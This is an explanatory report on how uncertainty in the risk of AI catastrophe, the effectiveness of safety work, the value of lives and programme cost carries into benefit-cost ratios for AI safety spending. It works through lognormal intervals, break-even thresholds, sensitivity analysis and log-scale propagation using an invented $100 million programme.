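# How uncertainty is carried into cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety spending

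## What a benefit-cost ratio for AI safety spending contains

Cost-benefit analysis is a standard way for governments to decide whether a project is worth its cost. Analysts put a money value on what the project achieves and compare it with what the project costs. Dividing benefits by costs gives the benefit-cost ratio, and a ratio above 1 means the benefits exceed the costs. Subtracting costs from benefits gives the net benefit. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It concludes that governments should spend much more on prevention, even if the analysis gives no weight to future generations.

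AI safety spending means money for research, testing and oversight that aims to lower the chance of a disaster caused by advanced AI. What the money buys is a slightly smaller chance of an event that has never happened. Nobody can count the disasters averted, so analysts build up the benefit by multiplying several quantities:

R = p × f × V / C

R is the benefit-cost ratio, p is the chance of an AI catastrophe without the programme, and f is the share of that risk the programme removes. V is the monetary value of the loss avoided by preventing the catastrophe, and C is the cost of the programme.

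### A running example

The following programme is invented, with round numbers. It costs $100 million. Without it the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and the programme removes 0.01% of that risk, one part in ten thousand. The catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, and at $10 million per life the loss comes to $3.4 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). Then

R = 0.01 × 0.0001 × $3.4 quadrillion / $100 million = 34

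The same calculation is easier to follow in deaths. One percent times 0.01% is one in a million, so the programme lowers each American's risk of dying by one in a million. Across 340 million people, that averts 340 deaths on average. The analysis values each death averted at $10 million, for a total of $3.4 billion. The programme costs $100 million, or about $294,000 per death averted.

### Medians, means and factors

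A single number for each input doesn't show how uncertain some of them are, so analysts replace it with a probability distribution, which describes the possible values and how likely each is. The 5th percentile is the value with 5% of the probability below it. The median, or 50th percentile, has half the probability on either side. A 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

The mean is the average of all the values, each weighted by its probability, and it can be far from the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the probabilities that 1,321 AI researchers gave in 2023 for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers raised the mean but not the median.

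Some quantities are uncertain by factors rather than by amounts. A guess at f might be a hundred times too high or a hundred times too low, and the two errors may look about equally likely. The usual choice for such a quantity is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Its spread is the log standard deviation, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. On any normal curve the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so if the 90% interval of an input reaches a factor of 10 either way, its log standard deviation is ln 10 / 1.645 = 2.303 / 1.645 = 1.40. The same step for each input of the invented programme gives:

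| Input | Median | Factor either way | 90% interval | Log standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of catastrophe | 1% | 10 | 0.1% to 10% | 1.40 |
| f, share of risk removed | 0.01% | 100 | 0.0001% to 1% | 2.80 |
| V, value of the loss avoided | $3.4 quadrillion | 2 | $1.7 to $6.8 quadrillion | 0.42 |
| C, cost | $100 million | 1.5 | $67 to $150 million | 0.25 |

Multiplying or dividing the medians of independent lognormal quantities gives the median of the result, so 34 is the median of R. The mean of a lognormal quantity is higher than its median by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the log standard deviation. The mean of p is therefore about 2.7%, compared with a median of 1%, and the mean of f is about 0.5%, fifty times its median of 0.01%.

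A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but neither p nor f can exceed 100%. With the spreads in the table, it gives each about a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so.

### Where p comes from

No AI catastrophe on this scale has occurred, so p can't be calculated from past frequency, and estimates come from asking people. The newest large survey is the fourth in a series that AI Impacts, a research group, has run since 2016. The answers were collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 round, and the mean was 18.3%. Of those who answered, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 researchers, and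 about one in ten replied. It also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used to find researchers.

Forecasting panels estimate the probability of narrower events by specific dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026, the event is a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert forecast is a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. To get one value of p from these forecasts, an analyst has to pick a date and estimate how likely rapid progress is.

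Published figures differ in large part because they cover different events. The same panel put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 and used "catastrophic" to mean something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of such an outcome by 2030 on a business-as-usual path.

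The ratio is meaningless if p and V use different definitions of catastrophe. If the 1% in the running example referred to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of Americans, V would be $340 trillion and R would fall from 34 to 3.4. The AI Impacts question also doesn't match V in the example, because it includes permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, while V is the dollar value of deaths.

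The estimate also depends on when the risk falls. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's older, much-cited figure of a 10% existential risk from AI over a century. Ord multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. At a constant rate, 10% per century is about 1% per decade. Shulman and Thornley make this kind of conversion for AI, pandemics and nuclear war together, but they concede that the risk may not be spread evenly, since the critical years for AI could be more than a decade away. Since they wrote, several people who have worked on AI have put the danger much nearer. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives more than a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,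 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an interview in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss. The makers of that interview series admit that their sample is not representative.

In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of answers to the same question ran from 0% to 70%, by Kauk's count. That range does not translate directinto a distribution for p, because it measures how much researchers disagree with one another rather than how unsure each one is. It also begins at zero, which has no logarithm, so a lognormal curve cannot represent a researcher who rules the catastrophe out.

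The wording of a question can affect risk estimates even more than the respondents' expertise. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes an earlier study in which respondents put human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When the researchers asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the median fell by a factor of 750,000, to roughly 1 in 15 million. That question covered extinction from any cause, but nothing suggests that wording wouldn't also affect answers about AI alone. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), in International Business Times Australia, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, calls 10% within a decade not unreasonable but concedes that nobody knows how to estimate it.

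Language models' estimates are a poor reason to narrow the interval for p. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 models and got a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources came up in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the models likely echo their training data, including published polls. If so, treating their answers as 241 independent estimates would count the same human answers twice.

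The example's interval of 0.1% to 10% is reasonable for a deadly catastrophe by a given date, because the panel's six figures run from 0.08% to 10%. It is low for anyone who takes the AI Impacts survey at face value, because half of the researchers surveyed answered 10% or more. Such a reader would raise the median of p to 10%, which would raise the median of R to 340.

### Where V and C come from

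V is based on the value of a statistical life, the sum governments use to value small reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites US estimates of about $10 million or more from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation.

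The formula multiplies V by a one-in-a-million change in risk, and the official values are meant for small changes like this. Multiplying V by the whole population gives $3.4 quadrillion, which is almost 120 years of American GDP at the output of $85,000 per person that Jones gives. The formula doesn't require anyone to pay that amount, which would be impossible.

The factor of 2 either way covers ordinary disputes about the figure, such as how to adjust it for age. Jones considers a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. A catastrophe ten years away would take only 30 of those years, so Jones lowers the value from $10 million to $7.5 million. Applying the lower value to every American makes V $2.55 quadrillion, well within the interval.

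V also depends on whose lives are counted. Including everyone on Earth at the American value would multiply V by more than twenty, and including future generations, which Jones leaves out of his baseline, could multiply it by vastly more. These are choices about the purpose of the analysis, so a wider interval around $3.4 quadrillion would be a poor way to represent them.

The cost, C, is the easiest term to estimate. A programme has a budget that its managers can compare with past spending, and a factor of 1.5 in either direction allows for overruns and savings.

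### Why f has the least evidence behind it

Researchers have asked thousands of people about p, but f is harder to estimate because it compares two histories, one with the programme and one without it, and only one can be observed. If no catastrophe occurs, that would be consistent with a programme that worked, but also with a useless programme and a danger that was never real. More data would hardly help, because in the running example the programme lowers the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9999%, and no conceivable amount of experience could reveal a change that small.

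Analysts mostly assume a value for how much the spending reduces risk. Jones's spending model uses two quantities, the share of the risk that any amount of money could eliminate and the share of that part that a full year of GDP would eliminate. He gives both uniform distributions, from 0 to 100% for the first and from 0 to 99% for the second. Ranges this wide assume almost no information, which seems fair. They also concern spending on the scale of a national economy, so applying them to a $100 million programme requires a further guess about how much more the first dollars achieve than the later ones.

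*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to providing expert evidence on f. When its experts assumed that pragmatic mitigations were in place, the number of risks they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. This suggests they think mitigation can achieve a good deal, but it does not yield a value of f, because a risk that drops from 11% to 9% lowers the count by one, as does a risk that drops from 50% to 1%. The experts were also considering mitigation by a whole society, whereas f in the formula measures the effect of one budget.

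The estimate of f therefore has to rest on judgement about the programme itself. Someone might guess that 2% of the risk comes from the failure that the programme addresses, that the work has a 5% chance of solving it, and that AI companies have a 10% chance of adopting a solution they would otherwise have lacked. The product is 0.01%, the median for f in the example. If each of the three guesses is too high by a factor of about 4.6, the product is too high by a factor of 100. Errors of that size would not be surprising in guesses like these, so the interval for f has to be very wide.

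### Three kinds of uncertainty

The uncertainty in the table above is all parameter uncertainty, which means not knowing the true value of an input. There are two other kinds, and widening the intervals for p, f, V and C does not account for them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had to deal with all three kinds of uncertainty in the tool it released in 2023 for comparing spending on global health, animal welfare and existential risk.

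Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model has the right inputs and combines them correctly. The formula for R has no input for harm done by the programme. A safety project could backfire, for instance by giving developers false confidence, and f would then be negative. A lognormal f can never be negative, however wide its interval. Rethink Priorities allowed for backfire by giving AI projects, by default, a nontrivial chance of raising the risk they were meant to reduce. It still warned that its model did not capture uncertainty about the model's own structure, and that the results would span too narrow a range if the chosen inputs were wrong. C can also omit real costs, such as the benefits lost when a programme delays useful AI products, because they do not appear in any budget.

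Part of the structure is the correlation between inputs, which is measured on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that two inputs have no linear relationship. A positive correlation means that high values of one tend to come with high values of the other, and a negative correlation means that they tend to come with low values. Rethink Priorities drew each of its inputs independently and named this as a weakness, because an overlooked correlation between very uncertain inputs could reverse a comparison between projects. In the formula for R, p and f would be negatively correlated if safety work achieved least in the worlds with the most dangerous AI.

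The ratio is also uncertain because of chance in how events turn out, which would remain even if every input were exact and the structure correct. Suppose p is exactly 1% and f exactly 0.01%. The programme then has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. If it does, it saves $3.4 quadrillion for $100 million, a realised ratio of 34 million. Otherwise it saves nothing and the ratio is zero. The figure of 34 is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by probability, and no actual programme would return it. An analyst can account for chance in the average, for example by cutting the benefit by 30% for a project with a 30% chance of failing. Rethink Priorities instead let critical events succeed or fail at random in each run of its model, so that users could see how often the money achieved nothing.

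## The case for single estimates, scenarios and break-even thresholds

An analyst who uses one number for each input can write the whole calculation on one line. A reader who doubts the 1% can replace it with 0.1% and recalculate in seconds. Distributions are harder to check because the reader has to judge the width and shape of every curve as well as its middle. The widths are often guesses too. In the running example, the interval for f (a factor of 100 either way) rests on no more evidence than the median of 0.01%.

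A decision may also need less than a full distribution. A government deciding whether to fund a programme mainly needs to know whether the ratio is above the threshold, and a rough calculation can sometimes settle that. Knowing whether the ratio is 34 or 340 would be of little further use.

### A case built on low estimates

Shulman and Thornley argue this way for a ten-year package of US government spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they put the chance of one from these three sources at about 1.85% over the next decade. The package would cost less than $400 billion, and they expect it to lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make this plausible, they ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ wherever we are unsure of the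 facts. They claim the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000 of these worlds.

If five billion of fewer than 9 billion people die, that is at least five in nine, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that averts 181,500 deaths on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit arrives later than the cost, so Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion and a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6.

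Most of these choices lower the ratio. The calculation uses a value per life below the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a discount rate above the 3% that regulators also use. It assumes the government pays the full cost at the start and receives the whole benefit at the end, and it ignores foreign lives and smaller catastrophes. If the ratio is still above 1, more realistic inputs should raise it further. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the risk reduction.

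| Assumptions | Benefit | Ratio at a cost of $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points, $7 million per life, 7% discount, only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| The same, with Americans born later included | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 points, $7 million per life, 7% discount | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life, 3% discount | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

The risk reduction is the least certain input. The value of a life and the discount rate come from government agencies, but the 0.1 points is a judgement made in the chapter, which cites lack of space for not defending it in full. If that figure is too high by more than a factor of about 1.6, the true reduction is below 0.062 points, or 1 in 1,600, and the ratio falls below 1.

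AI safety and governance are also a small part of the package, accounting for up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. Most of the rest is for pandemic prevention. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the measures would have to remove a fifth of a 1% annual risk. AI safety lacks a comparable argument because both the risk and the reduction are guesses, whereas the size of the pandemic risk comes from the historical record.

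Under the same low values, the $10 billion for AI safety alone would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. With Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI per century, that is about 0.15% of the decade's AI risk.

### Working backwards from the threshold

Break-even analysis starts from the ratio an analyst requires and solves for the input that would produce it. In the running example, with p, V and C at their medians and R set to 1:

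f = C / (p × V) = $100 million / (0.01 × $3.4 quadrillion) ≈ 0.0003%

That is a 34th of the median. At $10 million per life, a $100 million programme has to avert ten deaths on average to break even, and this one averts 340.

Judging whether f is at least 0.0003% is easier than estimating f itself. The median of f was the product of three guesses, one of them a 10% chance that AI companies would adopt the programme's solution. The programme still breaks even if that chance alone drops to 0.3%, or if all three guesses are too high by a factor of 3.2. People who know the field can argue about numbers like these. The US Office of Management and Budget recommends that agencies report break-even values, a practice it calls threshold analysis, as one aid among several.

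Jones derives a break-even condition for his own model of national spending. The best amount to spend is zero when, approximately,

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a full year of GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is the expected value of the lives at stake in the removable part of the risk, as a multiple of annual GDP per person. His central values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of his central 1%, the product would fall to 0.3 and the right amount to spend would be zero. The case for some spending therefore holds if the product is overestimated by up to a factor of three, a small margin for inputs this uncertain.

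A threshold can also apply to the risk itself. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a hypothetical planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept a one-off extinction risk from transformative AI only if it were below 0.28%. The median answers in the AI Impacts surveys, 5% and then 10%, are far above that. Even at a risk of 1%, which Growiec and Prettner place at the bottom of the expert range, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate it. This is an estimate of what removing all the risk would be worth, not of how much risk a given budget would remove.

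A break-even value settles a decision when the margin is larger than the plausible error. In the running example, the margin is a factor of 34. The errors allowed for p, V and C are all smaller than that, so none of them alone would bring the ratio below 1. But f could be wrong by a factor of 100, which puts its break-even value inside its 90% interval. A cautious reader will therefore want to know how likely f is to fall below its break-even value, and estimating that requires at least a rough distribution for f.

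### Changing one input at a time

To show how much each input matters, analysts often move it to a low value and then a high one while they hold the others at their central values. This is one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, describe the usual picture, a tornado diagram, which has one bar per input showing how far the result moves. With the ends of the 90% intervals, the running example gives:

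| Input moved | R at its unfavourable end | R at its favourable end |
|---|---|---|
| f, share of risk removed | 0.34 | 3,400 |
| p, chance of catastrophe | 3.4 | 340 |
| V, value of the loss avoided | 17 | 68 |
| C, cost | 23 | 51 |

The table shows that f matters most and that better accounting for the cost would hardly help. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out that when only one input changes, any change in the result must come from that input. This makes varying one input at a time useful in an argument, and Jones also does this before running simulations.

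The table's flaw is that it doesn't show what happens when several inputs are wrong together. If p is 0.1%, ten times below its median, R is 3.4 and the programme still passes. The result is the same if only f is low, at 0.001%, also ten times below its median. If both are that low, R is 0.34 and the programme fails. If p is 10% and f is 1%, R is 34,000, ten times the highest figure in the table. The longest bar therefore understates the full range of uncertainty.

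Thin margins make this worse. In Jones's break-even condition, halving either the risk or the effectiveness of spending lowers the product from 3 to 1.5, so some spending is still worthwhile. Halving both lowers it to 0.75, and the best amount to spend is zero.

The problem grows with the number of inputs. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) illustrates this with a cube whose sides represent three inputs, with the central estimate in the middle. Varying one input at a time reaches the faces but never the corners, where all three inputs are extreme. With ten inputs, this method leaves more than 99.75% of the space of possible combinations unexplored. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed more than 100 studies that value a firm's freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment, and found a strong overreliance on the method. They note that it misses joint effects even in a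 model as simple as price times quantity, which is a product, like R.

For a plain product, a reader can work out the extreme cases by hand. If all four inputs are at their unfavourable ends, R is lower by a factor of 10 × 100 × 2 × 1.5 = 3,000, which brings it down to about 0.01. This overstates the downside, because each input has only a 5% chance of being that bad or worse. If the inputs are independent, all four would be that bad about once in 160,000 cases. A fair 90% interval for R must be wider than the factor of 100 from f alone and narrower than the factor of 3,000 from all four inputs together, but one-at-a-time analysis can't determine where it lies between them.

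Scenario analysis changes several inputs together in a few chosen combinations, as in the table of results for Shulman and Thornley's package. It suits cases where people disagree about which kind of world they are in. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Using those figures as p gives R values of 34 and 170, and readers can pick the one that matches their view of AI progress. But Kozlova and Yeomans point out that readers can't tell from a scenario which input changed the result, and that a few scenarios cover few of the possibilities. In the package's results, the ratio rises from 8 to 20 when the value of a life and the discount rate change together. Separating their effects takes another calculation, which gives a factor of about 1.7 for the value of a life and 1.5 for the discount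 rate. Scenarios also usually come without probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether the pessimistic one is very unlikely or as likely as not.

A single figure can suggest more precision than its inputs justify. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave this reason in January 2026 when it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of its air-pollution rules, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency said it would look for other techniques and still quantify the cuts in emissions. A New York Times headline said, unfairly, that the EPA now valued human life at "Zero Dollars". This suggests that withdrawing an uncertain estimate can mislead as badly as publishing it without a range.

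### Whether 1 is the right threshold

All the break-even values for the running example assume that averting a death is worth $10 million. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) set off a short dispute about this assumption. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The post compares Jones's results with global AI safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024 and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. A commenter, Midtermist12, replied that charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the official value of $10 million. If the same money could go to those charities, AI safety spending would need a benefit-cost ratio of 2,000 to match them.

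The running example falls well short of that. At $5,000 per life, $100 million would save 20,000 people, against the programme's average of 340.

Impatient_Longtermist answered that Jones was doing a different kind of analysis. He uses the official value of a life and counts only Americans over the next 20 years, which keeps his work in line with standard government analysis. Such analysis values benefits by what citizens are willing to pay for them. Shulman and Thornley explain that researchers estimate this by asking people or by observing choices, such as how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. A benefit-cost ratio above 1 therefore means that citizens receive something they value more than its cost. A global health charity may save far more lives with the money, but that doesn't show that taxpayers would choose to spend it there.

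This answer seems good for a government but poor for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible. Governments have limited budgets too, so a programme with a benefit-cost ratio just above 1 won't get funded if other programmes do better. Shulman and Thornley argue that their package would save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental regulations. On their low estimate, it costs about $2.2 million per life saved.

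Thresholds between 1 and 2,000 are also in use. US medical analysts often cite $50,000 per year of healthy life gained, which Shulman and Thornley consider arbitrary and out of date. Adjusting it for inflation and growth since the mid-1990s would bring it above $100,000. At $100,000, a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, it is worth half that, so the package would have to reduce risk by more to justify its cost.

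The donor's comparison also uses two different populations. The $5,000 figure applies to a life anywhere in the world, while the 340 deaths averted are all American. If the same catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth, about 8.2 billion people, the programme averts 8,200 deaths on average, at about $12,000 each. The charities are then 2.4 times as cost-effective as the programme, rather than 59 times.

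The charities' cost per life saved also depends on the amount spent. Jones's lower figure for the United States, 1% of GDP, is about $290 billion a year. At $5,000 per life, that would save 58 million people a year, close to the number who die worldwide from all causes, so the cost per life could not stay that low. Midtermist12 concedes that global health programmes may face bottlenecks as they grow. The objection still applies, however, to a $100 million programme.

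The share of risk that the running example must remove depends on the threshold and on p:

| p | $10 million per life, Americans only (threshold of 1) | $5,000 per life, Americans only (threshold of 2,000) | $5,000 per life, everyone on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003% | 5.9% | 0.24% |
| 1% | 0.0003% | 0.59% | 0.024% |
| 10% | 0.00003% | 0.059% | 0.0024% |

With f at its median of 0.01%, the programme passes the government's test at all three values of p. For a donor who counts only American deaths, it fails at all three. A donor who counts everyone should fund it if p is 10% but not if p is 1%.

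## The case for first-order and closed-form methods

Changing one input at a time showed only that the 90% interval for R extends somewhere between a factor of 100 and a factor of 3,000 either way. Formulas for uncertainty propagation calculate the uncertainty in a result from the uncertainty in its inputs, and can determine the interval's width with only a pocket calculator. The best-known formula, the first-order method, is an approximation. In its ordinary form it fails badly on the running example, but taking logarithms first makes it exact.

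### The first-order formula

Suppose a result R depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, with central values m₁, m₂ and so on. A Taylor expansion rewrites R as its value at the central point, R₀, plus a term for the slope in each input, plus further terms for curvature and for inputs changing together. The first-order method, also called the delta method, keeps only the slopes:

R ≈ R₀ + c₁(x₁ − m₁) + c₂(x₂ − m₂) + …

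Each c is the change in R per unit of change in that input while the others stay at their central values. The right-hand side is a weighted sum, and the variance of a weighted sum (the square of its standard deviation) follows from a basic rule of statistics. With two inputs,

var(R) ≈ c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + 2c₁c₂ cov(x₁, x₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the standard deviations of the inputs, and cov is their covariance. The covariance equals the inputs' correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so it is zero if the inputs are independent. With more inputs, each one adds a squared term and each pair adds a covariance term.

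The Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (JCGM, 2008), the international reference for this formula, calls it the law of propagation of uncertainty. The standard deviations can come from repeated measurements or from judgement, so the method doesn't exclude inputs like p and f. But the Guide adds that such judgements usually draw on comparatively reliable information, which f lacks.

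To apply the formula to R = p × f × V / C, start with the slopes. The slope of R in p is f × V / C, which equals R / p. The slopes in f and V have the same form, and the slope in C is −R / C. Squaring these, multiplying by the variances and dividing everything by R² gives

(u_R / R)² ≈ (u_p / p)² + (u_f / f)² + (u_V / V)² + (u_C / C)²

Each pair of inputs also adds to the relative variance twice its correlation times its two relative standard deviations, with a minus sign if the pair includes C. The calculations below assume independent inputs, so these correlation terms are zero. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, gives the matching results for independent inputs. The variance of a product XY is approximately μ_Y²σ_X² + μ_X²σ_Y², where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. Dividing this by the squared product of the means, μ_X²μ_Y², gives the sum of the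 relative variances.

An analyst who can't work out the slopes by calculus can use a spreadsheet instead. JCGM suggests moving each input up and down by one standard deviation and taking half the resulting change in R. A tornado diagram shows much the same changes. The first-order method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, so it also covers cases where several inputs are wrong at once.

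### Where the approximation works and where it fails

For narrow lognormal quantities, the log standard deviation is close to the relative standard deviation, so we can take 0.42 for V and 0.25 for C from the table of inputs. If only V and C are uncertain, the relative standard deviation of the estimate is the square root of the sum of their squares (0.24), or 0.49. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, which is about 80% of the estimate of 34, so it runs from 7 to 61.

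The exact interval, calculated using the logarithms below, runs from 15 to 76. The first-order interval has about the right width but is too low, because it has to be symmetrical around 34, whereas uncertainty by factors extends further upwards than downwards. Using the exact means and standard deviations of V and C instead of the shortcut gives 6 to 66, which isn't much better.

With f uncertain as well, the method breaks down:

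| Uncertain inputs | First-order interval, ordinary scale | Interval on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| V and C | 7 to 61 | 15 to 76 |
| V, C and f | −125 to 193 | 0.32 to 3,600 |
| All four | −143 to 211 | 0.19 to 6,200 |

Every input is positive, so the ratio cannot be negative. The upper limits are also far too low. The shortcut makes the method look more accurate than it is, because it puts the standard deviation of f at 2.8 times its mean when the true figure is about 50 times. With exact means and standard deviations, the interval in the second row would run from about −148,000 to 152,000.

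The error comes from converting a standard deviation into an interval, which assumes that R is normally distributed. Curvature isn't the cause, since R is linear in f when the other inputs are fixed. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a supplement to the Guide, warns that the approach may be invalid when one input dominates the uncertainty and isn't normally distributed, and f meets both conditions.

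A second error appears when p and f are both uncertain. If two independent inputs have relative variances a and b, the relative variance of their product is exactly a + b + ab, but the first-order formula omits ab. For V and C, ab is about 0.01, while a + b is 0.26. For p and f, a is about 6 and b about 2,500, so ab is roughly six times as large as a + b. JCGM provides correction terms for such cases, but they assume normally distributed inputs.

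Dividing by C adds some curvature but causes little error. *Weighted spatial averages with missing observations* (2026) expands a ratio as an infinite series that converges only when the denominator is between zero and twice its mean. C has well under a 1% chance of exceeding twice its mean.

Statisticians mostly use the delta method on averages from large samples. As the sample grows, the errors become normal and so small that the product of any two is negligible. *The Delta-Method and Influence Function in Medical Statistics* (2022) therefore puts the central limit theorem, which explains why averages tend towards a normal curve, at the core of the method. But f doesn't come from a growing sample, so the usual justification doesn't apply to it.

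### The exact solution on the log scale

Taking the logarithm of a product turns it into a sum:

ln R = ln p + ln f + ln V − ln C

This is already a weighted sum, so the first-order method has nothing to approximate. JCGM makes the same point in a note on products of powers, where the logarithm gives an exact linear form. The variances of the logarithms add, including that of C, because squaring removes its minus sign:

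1.40² + 2.80² + 0.42² + 0.25² = 1.96 + 7.84 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 10.04

The log standard deviation of R is the square root of its log variance, or 3.17. Each logarithm is normally distributed, and a sum of independent normal quantities is also normal, so R is exactly lognormal. Its 90% interval runs from 0.19 to about 6,200, a factor of e^(1.645 × 3.17), or about 183, on either side of the median of 34.

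A reader can get the same result without using the standard deviations. The base-10 logarithms of the factors 10, 100, 2 and 1.5 are 1, 2, 0.30 and 0.18. Their squares add to 5.12, the square root of that is 2.26, and 10 to the power of 2.26 is about 183. Multiplying the factors together would give 3,000, but the interval is much narrower because independent errors partly cancel.

The formula also gives the chance of falling short of any threshold. Under the lognormal assumption, f has about a 10% chance of falling below its break-even value. With all four inputs uncertain, R has about a 13% chance of being below 1 and about a 10% chance of exceeding 2,000, the ratio at which the programme would match GiveWell's charities for a donor who counts only American lives.

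The variances of the inputs' logarithms add as long as the inputs are positive and independent, even if they aren't lognormal. The interval and the probabilities do depend on the shapes of the distributions, especially that of f. Taking logarithms can also show that a distribution contains more information than it seems to. Jones's uniform distribution from 0 to 100% for how much risk money could eliminate has a log variance of only 1, about half that of p, even though it looks like near-total ignorance. It puts half the probability above 50% and only 1% below 1%.

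### What each input contributes

Because the variances add, each input accounts for a definite share of the total. The last column below shows how much the interval would narrow if an analyst learned that one input equals its median.

| Input | Variance of its logarithm | Share of the total | 90% interval for R if this input were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, share of risk removed | 7.84 | 78% | 3.0 to 390 |
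| p, chance of catastrophe | 1.96 | 20% | 0.32 to 3,600 |
| V, value of the loss avoided | 0.18 | 2% | 0.19 to 5,900 |
| C, cost | 0.06 | under 1% | 0.19 to 6,100 |

Knowing V or C exactly would barely narrow the interval. Knowing p exactly would help more, but the interval would still span a factor of about 11,000. Research that only reduced the uncertainty in f from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 would narrow the interval to between 1.2 and 970, putting the lower limit above break-even.

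This is a reason to study whether safety work succeeds and whether AI companies adopt it, rather than run another survey about the chance of catastrophe. But the shares only show how much the uncertainty could be narrowed, not what the research would cost. If nobody can find good evidence about f, a cheap study of p could be a better use of money, even though p accounts for only a fifth of the variance.

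The shares also depend on the interval widths the analyst chose. The factor of 100 for f assumes that the three guesses behind it are all wrong in the same direction. If the three errors are independent instead, and each guess has a 90% interval of a factor of 4.6 either way, the squares add as before and the interval for f extends by a factor of only 14 either way. The interval for R then runs from 0.92 to about 1,250, and f's share of the variance drops to 54%.

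If the three guesses behind f were independent, each would have to be uncertain by a factor of 14 to make f uncertain by a factor of 100. A factor of 14 would take the 10% chance of adoption past 100%. The wide interval for f is therefore easier to defend if the three errors tend to go in the same direction, which seems likely when one optimistic or pessimistic person makes all three guesses.

### Fieller's interval and the cost per unit of risk removed

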